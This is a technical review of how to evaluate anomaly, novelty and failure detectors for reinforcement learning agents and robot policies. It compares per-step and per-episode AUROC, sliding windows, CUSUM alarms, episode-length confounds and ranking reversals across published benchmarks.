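A literature search found no reinforcement learning study that reports both per-step and per-episode AUROC for the same detectors, or that compares several rules for turning step scores into episode scores. Such a study may exist, but the best-known ones report only per-step or only per-episode AUROC.

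In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) scored single states by the entropy of the policy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability evenly over the possible actions. They trained agents on four levels of the platform game CoinRun and treated states from newly generated levels as positives. They tested only the eight of forty trained policies that reached the maximum return.

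The median AUROC over these eight was 0.74 with the policy saved after its first update and 0.63 with the fully trained policy. Three detectors that did not use the policy had medians between 0.65 and 0.69. Each policy's test set had about 20,000 states, roughly half of them from new levels.

How well the detectors would identify whole runs on new levels also depends on how strongly the scores within a run are correlated. If every step of a run is affected and the scores are independent and normal, averaging $n$ steps raises an AUROC of $a$ to $\Phi(\sqrt{n}\,\Phi^{-1}(a))$. Ten steps would raise 0.74 to 0.98 and 0.63 to 0.85. But if the score stays constant within a run, averaging has no effect. So if the first detector's scores were constant within each run and the second's were independent, averaging ten steps would reverse their order, leaving the first at 0.74 and raising the second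 to 0.85. Entropy probably falls between these extremes, since successive frames of a level look alike.

In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) also scored individual samples, using the agent's uncertainty about the value of its actions. They tested this in a small grid maze and a version of LunarLander with a movable landing pad. They pooled the samples from 30 runs and reported the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, rather than AUROC. The best F1 score in LunarLander was 0.903, for the configuration that differed most from training.

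Their threshold is the mean uncertainty on the training data plus one standard deviation. If the scores were normally distributed, about 16% of clean samples would exceed it, and 97% of clean episodes with twenty independent steps would contain at least one false alarm. A threshold that works for individual samples may therefore be useless when applied to an episode's maximum score.

The same study also plots uncertainty averaged over 30 runs against the agent's return in the grid maze. With an ensemble, average uncertainty rose as return fell. With a method that randomly disables parts of the network, uncertainty dropped sharply between two configurations even though return also fell. This comparison uses whole-run summaries, but it includes no AUROC to compare with the F1 scores.

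A third study, *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), does not specify whether its AUROCs are computed over episodes or steps. It compares uncertainty in normal and altered environments, using ten episodes of each. Each AUROC is therefore based on 100 pairs if the unit is the episode, or many more if it is the step, though those pairs still come from only twenty episodes.

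### From steps to episodes in CartPole3D

*Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D* (Boult, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) works at the level of episodes from the start. An agent must balance a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps while other objects move around it. Each trial has 200 episodes, and the novelty begins after an unknown number of normal episodes.

Boult and colleagues' detector first calculates 64 measures, such as velocities and prediction errors. For each one, it uses the tail of the measure's normal distribution to estimate a probability that reflects how extreme the value is, then adds these probabilities to score the step. They found the step scores too noisy to use directly for alarms, because a trial contains so many steps that false alarms become likely.

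They therefore summarize each episode by the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of its step scores and compare these with the normal values $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$. The episode score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

$$\text{KL} = \ln\frac{\sigma_n}{\sigma_t} + \frac{\sigma_t^2 + (\mu_t - \mu_n)^2}{2\sigma_n^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

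A sustained rise increases the score through the mean, and a spike increases it mainly through the standard deviation. But the divergence also rises when the step scores are unusually low, and low scores don't count as evidence of novelty under the maximum or the mean. For the two invented detectors with 500-step episodes, the divergence gives an AUROC of about 0.59 for A and 0.997 for B. These results are much closer to those of the mean than to those of the maximum, because one spike hardly changes the standard deviation of 500 scores.

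The detector then accumulates evidence over successive episodes. It found every novelty in the "agent" and "action" categories, with average delays of 3.8 and 8.6 episodes and no false alarms. It found almost none in the "relation" and "interaction" categories, which had little effect on the agent's ability to balance the pole.

Boult and colleagues also tried a version that assumed normal distributions for the 64 measures. Combining the measures by sum or maximum caused false alarms in 100% of trials. When they zeroed the contribution of any value within three standard deviations of its mean, the false-alarm rate fell to 17–33%, depending on the type and difficulty of the novelty. This change removes only small deviations, which matter little individually but add up over many steps and episodes. The scale of the scores therefore affected the accumulated result, although this example concerns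 how measures combine within a step and the study reports no AUROC.

*NovPhy* (2023), a test of physical reasoning, reports the share of trials in which the agent detects novelty after it begins without an earlier false alarm, and the number of tasks the agent needs to detect it. These measures are useful to an operator but can't be converted into per-step or per-episode AUROC.

### Alarm times as indirect evidence

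Some studies report AUROC together with the time to the first alarm. With a constant threshold, a detector has raised an alarm by step $t$ if and only if its highest score so far has reached the threshold. Alarm time therefore depends on the running maximum, so a conflict between AUROC and alarm time may resemble one between per-step scores and the episode maximum.

Nasvytis and colleagues found that detection speed and AUROC mostly ranked the detectors the same way. DEXTER detected anomalies much sooner than PEDM in most settings when both used CUSUM, and it also had the higher AUROC. PEDM's average AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.59 for the three kinds of correlated noise, so its scores contained little signal for any rule to use.

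Zollicoffer and colleagues found that AUROC and detection delay sometimes rank detectors differently. They compared their inequality-based detector with PP-Mare, which measures the difference between the image a world model predicts and the one it reconstructs after receiving the actual observation. When they changed gravity in the video game SeaQuest, the inequality-based detector had the higher AUROC (0.949 versus 0.882), but PP-Mare had the shorter average delay (24.1 steps versus 45.8). Both had false-positive rates of at most 1% in the unaltered game, so PP-Mare's shorter delay isn't obviously explained by a tendency to raise alarms more readily.

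In a modified version of Boxing, the inequality-based detector again had a higher AUROC than PP-Mare (0.708 compared with 0.605) but a longer delay (52.6 steps compared with 22.5). PP-Mare also had a higher false-positive rate (4%, compared with at most 1%), so its shorter delay may be partly due to more frequent alarms.

Neither case isolates the effect of aggregation. The inequality-based detector's AUROC uses the graded value on one side of the inequality, but its alarm depends on both sides, so the two figures measure different outputs of the same detector.

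### Maximum against mean in a robot-failure test

Ahmed and colleagues directly compared the maximum and the mean, but for combining monitors rather than time steps. They trained three monitors on the same features, put their scores on a common scale, and took either the largest score or the average. They calculated all the AUROCs over whole attempts.

On a task in which the robot puts a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, the new method had an AUROC of 0.68 when it scored each episode by the largest step score and 0.84 when it used the average. A baseline monitor that used the policy's full internal activity had 0.74, so the new method ranks below the baseline with the largest score and above it with the average. In two sets of simulated tasks, the new method with the largest score did better than the baseline, by 0.93 to 0.91 in one set and 0.97 to 0.92 in the other.

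The stove result is weak evidence for the average. The robot failed 11 of 19 attempts, so each AUROC is based on only 88 pairs of one failed and one successful attempt, and the gap between 0.68 and 0.84 is about 14 pairs. The 95% intervals overlap widely, from 0.39 to 0.93 for the largest score and from 0.64 to 1.00 for the average. The average was also the best of several monitors the researchers tried on this task, so its AUROC is probably too high.

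A similar comparison over time steps could use OOD-RL-Bench's existing step scores and would need no new reinforcement learning experiments. Scoring each episode by the maximum, the mean and the mean of the top ten step scores would show whether the ranking of detectors changes.

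## Sliding windows, running sums and episode length

Some scores combine evidence from several steps without needing the whole episode. A sliding window averages the last $L$ step scores, and a running sum carries evidence forward from earlier in the run. Both give a new score at every step, so an evaluator can still calculate a per-step AUROC. The result depends on the window length, how each window is labelled and how the sum resets. Sums and maxima also tend to grow with the length of the run, which can make a detector look good or bad for reasons unrelated to its response to the fault.

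### What a window gains and loses

Suppose again that step scores are independent and normal with standard deviation 1, and that a fault raises their mean by $d$ on every step after onset. Averaging $L$ scores cuts the standard deviation to $1/\sqrt{L}$. But just after onset, most of the window still consists of clean steps. If $k$ of its $L$ steps are perturbed, its mean rises by only $dk/L$, and it scores higher than an independent clean window with probability

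$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{dk}{\sqrt{2L}}\right)$$

For a single step, the AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$. The window does better only when $k$ exceeds $\sqrt{L}$, so a ten-step window is worse than a single step for the first three steps after onset and better from the fourth. With $d=1$, the single-step AUROC is 0.76 throughout, while the ten-step AUROC is 0.59 on the first perturbed step, 0.81 on the fourth and 0.99 from the tenth.

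With a ten-step window, the first nine positive windows still contain clean steps, but they have little effect on the per-step AUROC when the post-onset segment is long. With onset at step 166 of 500, they are nine of 334 positive windows, and the ten-step window raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.98. With onset at step 490, they are nine of ten, and the AUROC is only 0.85.

Sliding windows favor detectors whose scores stay raised, as taking the mean over a whole episode does. Of the two invented detectors compared earlier, detector B has scores that rise by 0.3 on all 334 steps, and a ten-step window raises its per-step AUROC from 0.58 to 0.75. The same window raises the AUROC of detector A, which has a single spike of 5, from 0.50 to 0.51.

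The gain from averaging also depends on how quickly the noise changes. If neighboring scores have a correlation of 0.95, averaging twenty of them reduces the standard deviation by only 14%, compared with 78% for independent scores. Suppose one detector has this correlated noise and its score rises by 1 single-step standard deviation, while another has independent noise and a rise of 0.5. The first detector has the higher AUROC on single steps (0.76 against 0.64) but the lower AUROC with full twenty-step windows (0.80 against 0.94). Smoothing every detector's scores equally can therefore change their order.

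### Labelling windows that straddle the onset

Evaluations commonly give each window the label of its last step. DEXTER does this because it scores each time step from the last ten states. If the perturbation lasts to the end of the episode, this rule labels a window positive exactly when it contains a perturbed step.

An evaluator could instead require at least half of a window's steps to be perturbed, or drop mixed windows. The choice hardly matters when the post-onset segment is long. With onset at step 166, the ten-step window above has an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99 under all three rules. The next table uses an onset at step 490 and adds a single-step detector with a rise of 1.5.

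| Rule for a positive | Single-step detector | Ten-step window |
|---|---|---|
| Last step is perturbed | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| At least half the steps are perturbed | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| All steps are perturbed, mixed windows dropped | 0.86 | 0.99 |

The single-step detector scores slightly higher under the last-step rule, but the windowed detector scores much higher under the other rules, which remove the steps where it is slow. The last-step rule is the fairest for a monitor that has to act immediately. Dropping mixed windows is reasonable for searching a recording for long faults, if the paper also reports the delay.

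Published tests include episodes that end soon after onset. Nasvytis and colleagues allow onset as late as five steps before the end, and in an episode with that onset, every positive DEXTER window contains at least five clean states.

The first few windows of an episode also need a rule, because fewer than $L$ scores are available. ACTI divides by the number of scores available, so its earliest averages are noisier than later ones. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* sums the scores without dividing, so its window scores start low and rise as the window fills, even if the step scores are constant. In a novelty test, that rise would add to the drift.

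### How much smoothing contributes to ACTI

ACTI averages its calibrated scores over twenty steps. Mittag and colleagues measured the effect of this averaging in all six environments, with ten policies in each, at the middle of five perturbation strengths. Lengthening the window from one step to twenty raised the matched-time AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and the average delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. They also tried windows of 5, 10 and 50 steps, and concluded that a five-step window keeps most of the accuracy with a shorter delay.

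The table compares this change with others. ACTI-Forward keeps the model that predicts the next state and drops the one that predicts the previous state. The occupancy score measures how unusual the current combination of state and action is.

| Change | Effect on AUROC | Effect on delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Average 20 steps instead of 1 | +0.040 | +4.0 |
| Calibrate at each time step, not globally | +0.009 | −16.4 |
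| Use actions (ACTI instead of STI) | +0.010 | −6.4 |
| Drop the backward model (ACTI-Forward) | +0.002 | −2.2 |
| Add the occupancy score | −0.001 | +4.7 |

The first two rows come from the middle strength, and the others are averages over all five. The AUROC effects in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from zero. Smoothing has by far the largest effect on AUROC. The backward model, which gave the method its name, adds nothing measurable, so Mittag and colleagues recommend ACTI-Forward.

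Smoothing may explain some of ACTI's lead over PEDM, because ACTI's scores are smoothed and PEDM's are single-step prediction errors. The lead, averaged over all strengths, is 0.041, about the size of the gain from smoothing. But that gain can't simply be subtracted from the lead, because the two figures average over different strengths and PEDM might gain less from smoothing than ACTI does. Averaging PEDM's existing scores over twenty steps would show how much of the lead comes from smoothing.

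One comparison suggests that how the scores are processed matters a lot. A plain forward model, which scores each step by its prediction error, has a mean AUROC of 0.911. ACTI-Forward also uses one forward model, but it calibrates and smooths the scores, and its mean is about 0.960. The two detectors also turn errors into scores differently, so calibration and smoothing don't explain the whole gap.

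### CUSUM and the DEXTER+C alarm

A window forgets everything older than $L$ steps. CUSUM has no fixed memory. In the version that Nasvytis and colleagues use, $A_t$ is the detector's score at step $t$, $\bar A$ is the mean score on clean data, and the running sum is

$$S_t = \max\bigl(0,\; S_{t-1} + A_t - \bar A\bigr), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

The detector raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. In the invented example below, the clean mean is 0.5, $\tau$ is 0.5 and the fault starts at step 4.

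| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Score minus clean mean | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Running sum | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

At step 1 the sum would be −0.1, so it resets to zero. It passes the threshold at step 5, one step after onset, because the excesses add up even though no single score after onset is extreme.

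DEXTER+C applies this rule to DEXTER's scores. Nasvytis and colleagues set it up in three stages:

1. They calculate $\bar A$ from half of a held-out set of clean data.
2. They run the sum over each clean episode in the other half and record its highest value.
3. They set $\tau$ at a high percentile of these maxima. Their target is a false alarm in 1% of clean episodes, so they use the 99th percentile.

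PEDM+C applies the same procedure to PEDM's scores. Taking the maximum over each episode is the right way to limit false alarms over a whole run, but the printed algorithm resets the sum to zero only in the test loop, not in the calibration loop. Without resets, the sum can fall far below zero and then climb back without setting a new maximum, whereas with resets the whole climb would count. The calibration maximum is therefore never higher than it would be with resets, and the threshold comes out too low.

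If clean scores are independent, the sum without resets is a random walk. When it exceeds a threshold in 1% of long runs, the sum with resets exceeds the same threshold in about 2%. This error is small, and it may exist only in the printed algorithm, not in the released code.

The same random-walk model shows how slow the rule can be. Many CUSUM charts subtract a little more than the clean mean, called slack, so that the sum tends to fall in normal operation. DEXTER+C subtracts only the mean, and its clean sum wanders upward roughly in proportion to the square root of time. For independent scores with standard deviation $\sigma$, a 1% false-alarm rate requires a threshold of about

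$$\tau \approx 2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{T}$$

If a fault raises the mean score by $\delta$, the running sum then takes about $\tau/\delta$ steps to rise from zero to the threshold. For a rise of one standard deviation, that is about 40 steps when $T=200$ and about 63 when $T=500$, so the same fault takes longer to detect if the clean episodes are longer. Positive correlation between scores raises the threshold further.

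### Higher AUROC, later alarm

Nasvytis and colleagues compared the detectors on 20 settings from the earlier benchmark by Haider and colleagues. The settings cover five kinds of fault, each at two strengths, in CartPole and in Reacher, a simulated arm that must touch a target. Each setting has an AUROC for the plain step scores of PEDM and DEXTER and an average detection time for their CUSUM versions.

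DEXTER has the higher AUROC in ten settings, and its CUSUM version, DEXTER+C, is faster than PEDM+C in all ten. PEDM has the higher AUROC in the other ten, but PEDM+C is slower than DEXTER+C in four of them.

| Setting | PEDM AUROC | DEXTER AUROC | PEDM+C time | DEXTER+C time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, minor action offset | 0.82 | 0.76 | 200.0 | 44.0 |
| Reacher, severe action factor | 0.95 | 0.69 | 196.6 | 53.3 |
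| Reacher, severe action offset | 0.98 | 0.66 | 192.3 | 65.6 |
| Reacher, severe force | 0.98 | 0.69 | 200.8 | 55.2 |

An episode without an alarm counts as the maximum episode length, about 200 steps. PEDM+C's averages in the table therefore mean it almost never raised an alarm, although PEDM's step scores in the Reacher settings seem to separate perturbed from clean steps almost perfectly.

This can happen, for example, when a few clean scores are very large. Suppose 98% of clean steps score 1, 2% score 100, and every perturbed step scores 2. The perturbed steps outrank 98% of clean ones, so the AUROC is 0.98. But the clean mean is 2.98, so each perturbed step lowers the running sum by 0.98 and never triggers the alarm. Taking logarithms would leave the AUROC at 0.98 and let the sum rise, because the mean logarithm of the clean scores is 0.09 and the logarithm of 2 is 0.69. Prediction errors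 can be very uneven, so PEDM may plausibly have this problem.

The way the paper reports AUROC is another possible cause. Nasvytis and colleagues give the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, because they count unusually low scores as evidence of a change too. A detector whose scores fall after onset can therefore have a reported AUROC of 0.98 when the ordinary AUROC is 0.02. The CUSUM rule only adds up scores above the clean mean, so it would never respond to such a fall. The printed results can't distinguish between these explanations, but a plot of PEDM's scores around onset could.

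Reporting the larger value also inflates the figures for weak detectors. If a useless detector's AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the reported value averages about 0.52. Differences of one or two hundredths near chance therefore mean little.

### Did early false alarms count as fast detections?

The paper defines detection time as the average number of steps before the detector classifies an anomalous episode as out-of-distribution. It doesn't specify when the count starts or how to treat an alarm raised before the anomaly's onset. Such an alarm is a mistake, but a careless evaluator might record it as a very short detection time.

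Some of the averages are as short as 1.1 steps. That is hardly possible if the count starts at reset, because onsets come at least five steps into the episode. Either the count must start at onset, or the faults in these 20 settings must be present from the first step, in which case no alarm could come before onset.

If early alarms counted as immediate detections, they would lower the average by only four steps at the intended false-alarm rate, because 2% of episodes would be scored as 0 steps instead of 200. For Reacher with a severe force, the gap is about 146 steps, and early alarms could explain all of it only if DEXTER+C raised them in nearly three quarters of episodes. The results tables don't include a measured false-alarm rate that would rule this out.

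DEXTER+C's average detection time is between 42 and 56 steps in 16 of the 20 settings, whatever the environment, the kind of fault or its strength. That might reflect how slowly its sum accumulates, but a detector that raised alarms regardless of the fault could produce the same pattern. Running DEXTER+C on new clean episodes would distinguish the two explanations. Nasvytis and colleagues found that two changepoint detectors from statistics raised alarms regardless of the fault, mostly within the first few steps of an episode, but they give no detection times for those detectors.

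### PEDM and DEXTER in the later re-test

The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest. Mittag and colleagues retested PEDM, DEXTER and DEXTER+C in their six-environment comparison, using matched-time negatives and counting the delay from onset. The results below are averaged over environments, four perturbations and five strengths.

| Measure | PEDM | DEXTER | DEXTER+C |
|---|---|---|---|
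| AUROC | 0.917 | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| AUPRC | 0.919 | 0.890 | 0.904 |
| False-positive rate at 95% recall | 0.220 | 0.206 | 0.285 |
| Delay (steps) | 12.5 | 46.4 | 131.8 |

PEDM now leads on both AUROC and delay. DEXTER has the lower false-positive rate when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of perturbed steps. The AUROC intervals of DEXTER and DEXTER+C overlap, but DEXTER+C has a clearly higher AUPRC. All three trail ACTI, which has an AUROC of 0.958 and a delay of 11.1 steps.

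The averages hide differences between environments. DEXTER beats PEDM in LunarLander (0.907 to 0.885) and Breakout (0.838 to 0.805), and DEXTER+C is slightly ahead of PEDM in HalfCheetah and Ant. PEDM's largest lead over DEXTER is in Acrobot (0.904 to 0.832).

In the 2024 settings, DEXTER did better on minor faults and PEDM did better on severe ones. In the re-test, PEDM did better even at the weakest fault strength, by 0.827 to 0.780, so DEXTER's earlier advantage does not extend to these faults. But the re-test repeated none of the 20 settings from 2024 and included nothing like the correlated noise for which Nasvytis and colleagues designed DEXTER, so it leaves open whether DEXTER's advantage on that noise would hold in a matched-time comparison. The re-test also left out PEDM+C, so the four reversals remain untested.

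DEXTER+C's long delay is also not a fair measure of how much CUSUM slows detection, because its threshold is set by a much stricter standard than the other detectors' thresholds. Theirs is the 95th percentile of clean step scores, which allows alarms on 5% of clean steps. DEXTER+C's is the 95th percentile of the highest scores in each clean episode, which allows an alarm in roughly 5% of clean episodes. DEXTER+C still exceeds its threshold on 4.2% of clean steps, probably because a running sum that has passed the threshold tends to stay above it for a long time.

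With a per-step threshold, a detector can also get a short delay by luck. A detector that ignores the fault but exceeds its threshold on 5% of steps, independently, raises its first alarm about 20 steps after onset on average. If its alarms cluster, the average wait is longer at the same alarm rate. Noisy step-by-step scores therefore have an advantage in delay over smooth ones, even when they respond to the fault no faster. A fair comparison would set every detector to the same rate of false alarms per clean episode.

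### How scores grow with episode length

So far the perturbed and clean runs have been equally long. But a fault can shorten an episode by making CartPole's pole fall, or lengthen it by keeping an agent from reaching its goal. An episode score may then reflect the run's length even if the fault changes no step score.

Suppose the step scores in all runs are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. If one run has $T_1$ steps and another has $T_2$, the highest score of all is equally likely to fall on any step. It therefore comes from the first run with probability

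$$\frac{T_1}{T_1+T_2}$$

A useless detector can look worse than chance or fairly informative when a fault changes episode length. If clean runs last 500 steps and the fault ends every perturbed run at step 250, the per-episode AUROC of its maximum score is 1/3. If the fault instead doubles the length of a 250-step task, the AUROC is 2/3.

The sum is far more sensitive to episode length than the maximum. If step scores have a mean and standard deviation of 1, the sum is about 500 ± 22 for the long runs and 250 ± 16 for the short ones. These distributions barely overlap, so the AUROC is almost exactly 0 or 1. The running sum in DEXTER+C is between the maximum and the sum in sensitivity. Its typical highest value grows with the square root of the length, so it doubles when a run is four times as long.

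Differences in episode length can reverse a ranking when scores are summed. A detector with a modest but real response to faults might have an AUROC of 0.8 when scored by its mean. A detector that outputs 1 at every step, scored by its sum, has an AUROC of 1 if every faulty episode is longer than every normal one.

### A robot study in which length gave away the answer

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* measured how far this can go in practice. It tests failure detection rather than novelty detection, so the positives are attempts in which a robot fails its task, whether or not the situation is new. An unfamiliar situation that the robot handles well is a negative.

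The robot policy, OpenVLA-OFT, controls a simulated arm. It uses camera images and a written instruction to plan eight actions, carries them out and plans again. An attempt stops as soon as the robot succeeds, but a failing attempt continues to the step limit. Successful attempts therefore took fewer planning steps (median 13) than failed ones (median 28), and the number of planning steps alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000.

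The study compared four detectors. Three measure how much the planned actions change when someone rewords the instruction, alters the image slightly or adds noise to the network's internal activity. The fourth compares each new plan with the previous one. The episode score was the maximum of a sliding-window average. The table compares results for whole episodes and for the first five planning steps, which every episode reached.

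| Detector | Whole attempt | First five planning steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction | 0.836 | 0.480 |
| Altered image | 0.959 | 0.444 |
| Noise in internal activity | 1.000 | 0.539 |
| Agreement with previous plan | 1.000 | 0.629 |

Two detectors look perfect when scored on whole attempts, but none can be distinguished from chance on the first five planning steps, where every confidence interval includes 0.5. Only 14 of the 500 attempts failed, so the test could easily have missed a moderate early signal. Early steps may also contain less evidence than late ones, so the drop in scores does not measure the effect of length alone. The whole-attempt scores are still no evidence of useful detection, because a step counter matches or beats all of them.

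A second set of 500 attempts, with a distracting mug on the table, had 51 failures and gave clearer results. Over the first five planning steps, the reworded-instruction detector had an AUROC of 0.600 (interval 0.512 to 0.683). The other three detectors had AUROCs between 0.509 and 0.524, with intervals that included chance. Step count over whole attempts had an AUROC of 0.999.

### Cumulative, windowed and single-step scores

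*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* compared running totals, windows and single steps directly. It, too, tested failure detection rather than novelty detection. Three of its five tasks were in simulation, such as stacking blocks, and two were on real robots, folding a rope and pushing a chair. The policies learned from human demonstrations, and the detectors learned only from successful attempts.

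*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* sums scores over a sliding window. It first compares this with summing all scores since the start, as the earlier method STAC does, using a constant threshold for both. The cumulative sum was sometimes more accurate, but its alarms came much later. It did best on tasks where failed attempts lasted much longer than successful ones, and the paper concludes that it detects failures mainly by their length.

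That conclusion is consistent with how a running sum works. If every step adds a positive amount and the threshold is high enough that almost no successful attempt crosses it, a failing attempt will cross it only after running unusually long. The alarm is then correct but too late to be of much use to an operator who wanted to intervene. In the chair task, the average attempt took 8 policy steps and the limit was 22, so a failing attempt could run well past the average length before triggering the alarm.

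The relationship between episode length and failure can vary, even within one set of tasks. In the block-sorting task, an attempt ended early if a block fell off the table, so some failures were short. A running sum is likely to miss these failures because it has little time to grow.

The second comparison was between the window and a single-step score. Without the window, the detectors raised alarms only slightly earlier and flagged most successful attempts as failures. The window reduced these false alarms and improved overall accuracy. The threshold may be partly responsible for the single-step score's false alarms, because this comparison used the simpler per-step threshold described earlier, which is prone to them. A stricter threshold would have reduced them too, but alarms would have come somewhat later.

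For each method, the study's main results use whichever window length from 1 to 50 scored best across all test environments. Every method had the same advantage, but each result is somewhat better than a user could expect when choosing a window without access to the test data. The general finding is still convincing, because a window should reduce the problems of isolated high scores and slow cumulative totals.

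### Taking length out of the comparison

The simplest remedy is to cut every run off at the same step. If every run reaches that step, length carries no information, but the test can then measure only early detection. In a novelty test with onset at step 166, for example, a cut at step 200 leaves 34 perturbed steps. If some faults end the run before the cut, the evaluator has to either drop those runs, which removes the most severe faults, or keep them at their shorter length, which brings the length effect back.

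*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* uses another remedy, risk-set detection, which compares only runs that have lasted equally long. In the test with the distracting mug, the ranking of detectors changed over time. From the first to the seventh planning step, the reworded instruction was the only informative detector, with AUROCs from 0.598 to 0.620. The others became informative from about the eighth step, and by about the twelfth, noise in internal activity and agreement with the previous plan had overtaken the reworded instruction, with AUROCs from 0.70 to 0.79.

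An operator who wants time to intervene would thus choose a different detector than an operator who only needs a reliable late warning. The evidence is modest because it comes from one policy in one altered setting, and the intervals are not corrected for testing four detectors at seven steps. By the later steps, only 85 to 175 of the 500 attempts were still running, and those that went on to succeed were unusually slow.

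In a novelty test, this kind of selection can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a fault crashes five of twenty perturbed runs before step 300. A detector with an AUROC of 1 on those five runs and 0.6 on the other fifteen has an AUROC of 0.70 over all twenty, but 0.60 over the runs still going at step 300. Another detector with 0.65 on every run would rank below it over all twenty runs and above it at step 300. Reporting the number of runs behind each AUROC helps readers notice this selection.

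Evaluators can also adjust the episode score for length. For a sum, they can divide by the number of steps, which gives the mean. For a maximum $m$ over $T$ independent steps, they can use

$$F(m)^T$$

where $F(m)$ is the share of clean steps that score at or below $m$. This is the probability that a clean run of the same length would have a maximum no higher than $m$. With standard normal scores, a maximum of 3.0 over 250 steps gives 0.71, and a maximum of 3.1 over 500 steps gives 0.62. The shorter run is therefore the more unusual one, although its maximum is lower.

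Step scores are rarely independent, so comparing a run's maximum score with the maximum scores of clean runs cut to the same length is safer. This requires clean runs at least as long as the perturbed one. If a fault lengthens the task, only the slowest clean runs are long enough, and they may not be typical.

Dividing a run's total score by its length stops the score from growing with length, but the mean can still depend on whether the run ended early. Suppose a detector scores 2 at each step when the LunarLander craft is in flight and 1 when it is at rest. A clean run with 250 steps of each has a mean of 1.5, while a run that crashes after 250 steps of flight has a mean of 2. The mean therefore separates the two runs even though the detector scores flight identically in both.

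Whether that is a fault in the test depends on its purpose. Someone who sorts recordings afterwards can use the length of each run, and may need only a step counter. A monitor that must act during the run can't use the final length because it isn't known yet. In both cases, the AUROC of the step count is an easy baseline to compute and report alongside the detectors' results. If a detector's per-episode AUROC is no higher than this baseline, the test hasn't shown that the sensors add anything.

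## Measured ranking reversals and how to tell them from noise

Changing the measure usually moves some detectors up the ranking and others down. Before drawing conclusions from the reordering, an evaluator needs to know how much the two rankings differ and whether the difference would appear again if the test were repeated.

### Counting disagreement

With $n$ detectors there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. A pair counts as reversed if one detector ranks higher on the first measure and the other ranks higher on the second. Kendall's tau converts the count into a number between −1 and 1. If there are no ties,

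$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{reversed pairs}}{n(n-1)/2} = 1 - 2\times\text{share of pairs reversed}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. It is 0 when half the pairs reverse, which is the average for two unrelated rankings. In Song and Lee's video study, 78 of 180 pairs reversed, which gives a tau of 0.13.

Here is an example with four invented detectors:

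| Detector | AUROC | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 30 |
| B | 0.89 | 10 |
| C | 0.80 | 20 |
| D | 0.60 | 40 |

B and C both overtake A on delay, and B takes first place. The other four of the six pairs keep their order, so tau is 0.33.

If only C and D had swapped, tau would be 0.67 and A would still be first. If only A and B had swapped, tau would be the same, but B would be first. A change in first place therefore matters more than tau to someone who will deploy a single detector. However, that change can depend on a gap as small as the 0.01 in AUROC between A and B. Neither tau nor first place reflects the size of the gaps, so the scores need to appear alongside them.

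### First by AUROC, last by delay

In OOD-RL-Bench, PEDM ranks first of eight detectors by matched-time AUROC and last by detection delay. If a detector raises no alarm after onset in an episode, Mittag and colleagues record a delay of 334 steps, the whole post-onset period. The table also gives the false-positive rate at 95% recall, which is the share of the clean twin's steps that a detector flags when its threshold is just low enough to catch 95% of perturbed steps. Ranks are in parentheses.

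| Detector | Matched-time AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% recall | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 (1) | 0.378 (1) | 271.9 (8) |
| Rolling time-series features | 0.839 (2) | 0.384 (2) | 49.2 (1) |
| Kernel density | 0.730 (3) | 0.609 (3) | 163.1 (6) |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 (4) | 0.642 (4) | 131.6 (4) |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 (5) | 0.668 (5) | 130.3 (3) |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 (6) | 0.743 (7) | 108.9 (2) |
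| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 (7) | 0.742 (6) | 261.6 (7) |
| CUSUM | 0.495 (8) | 0.806 (8) | 145.5 (5) |

Fifteen of the 28 detector pairs reverse order between AUROC and delay, and tau is −0.07, so the AUROC ranking is almost useless for predicting the delay ranking. PEDM is in seven of the 15 reversed pairs. Without it, eight of the remaining 21 pairs reverse, and tau is 0.24.

Only one pair of detectors ranks in the opposite order when measured by false-positive rate instead of AUROC, and their false-positive rates differ by 0.001. Of the three measures, only the delay depends on the detector's actual threshold.

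### How much the threshold explains

Most detectors in the benchmark raise an alarm when a score exceeds a high percentile of their clean scores. PEDM raises one only when a score exceeds the maximum from its clean validation data, so a single unusual clean step can set its threshold. Suppose 99% of clean steps score below 1, the other 1% score 50, and a fault makes every step score 5. The AUROC is 0.99. A detector with its threshold at the 95th percentile of clean scores raises an alarm at the first perturbed step, while one with its threshold at the maximum never raises an alarm.

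PEDM's results for the fault that multiplies every change of state look much like this. Its AUROC is 0.927, and a threshold that caught 95% of perturbed steps would flag only 17% of clean ones. But with its actual threshold, it takes an average of 297.3 steps to raise an alarm. The rolling time-series features detector has a slightly lower AUROC, 0.899, and takes an average of 26.9 steps.

In the follow-up, Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at the 95th percentile instead. PEDM had the shortest average delay of the eight kinds of detector that both studies tested, at 12.5 steps, compared with 38.9 for the rolling time-series features detector. Only four of the 28 pairs of detectors reversed order between AUROC and delay, and tau was 0.71.

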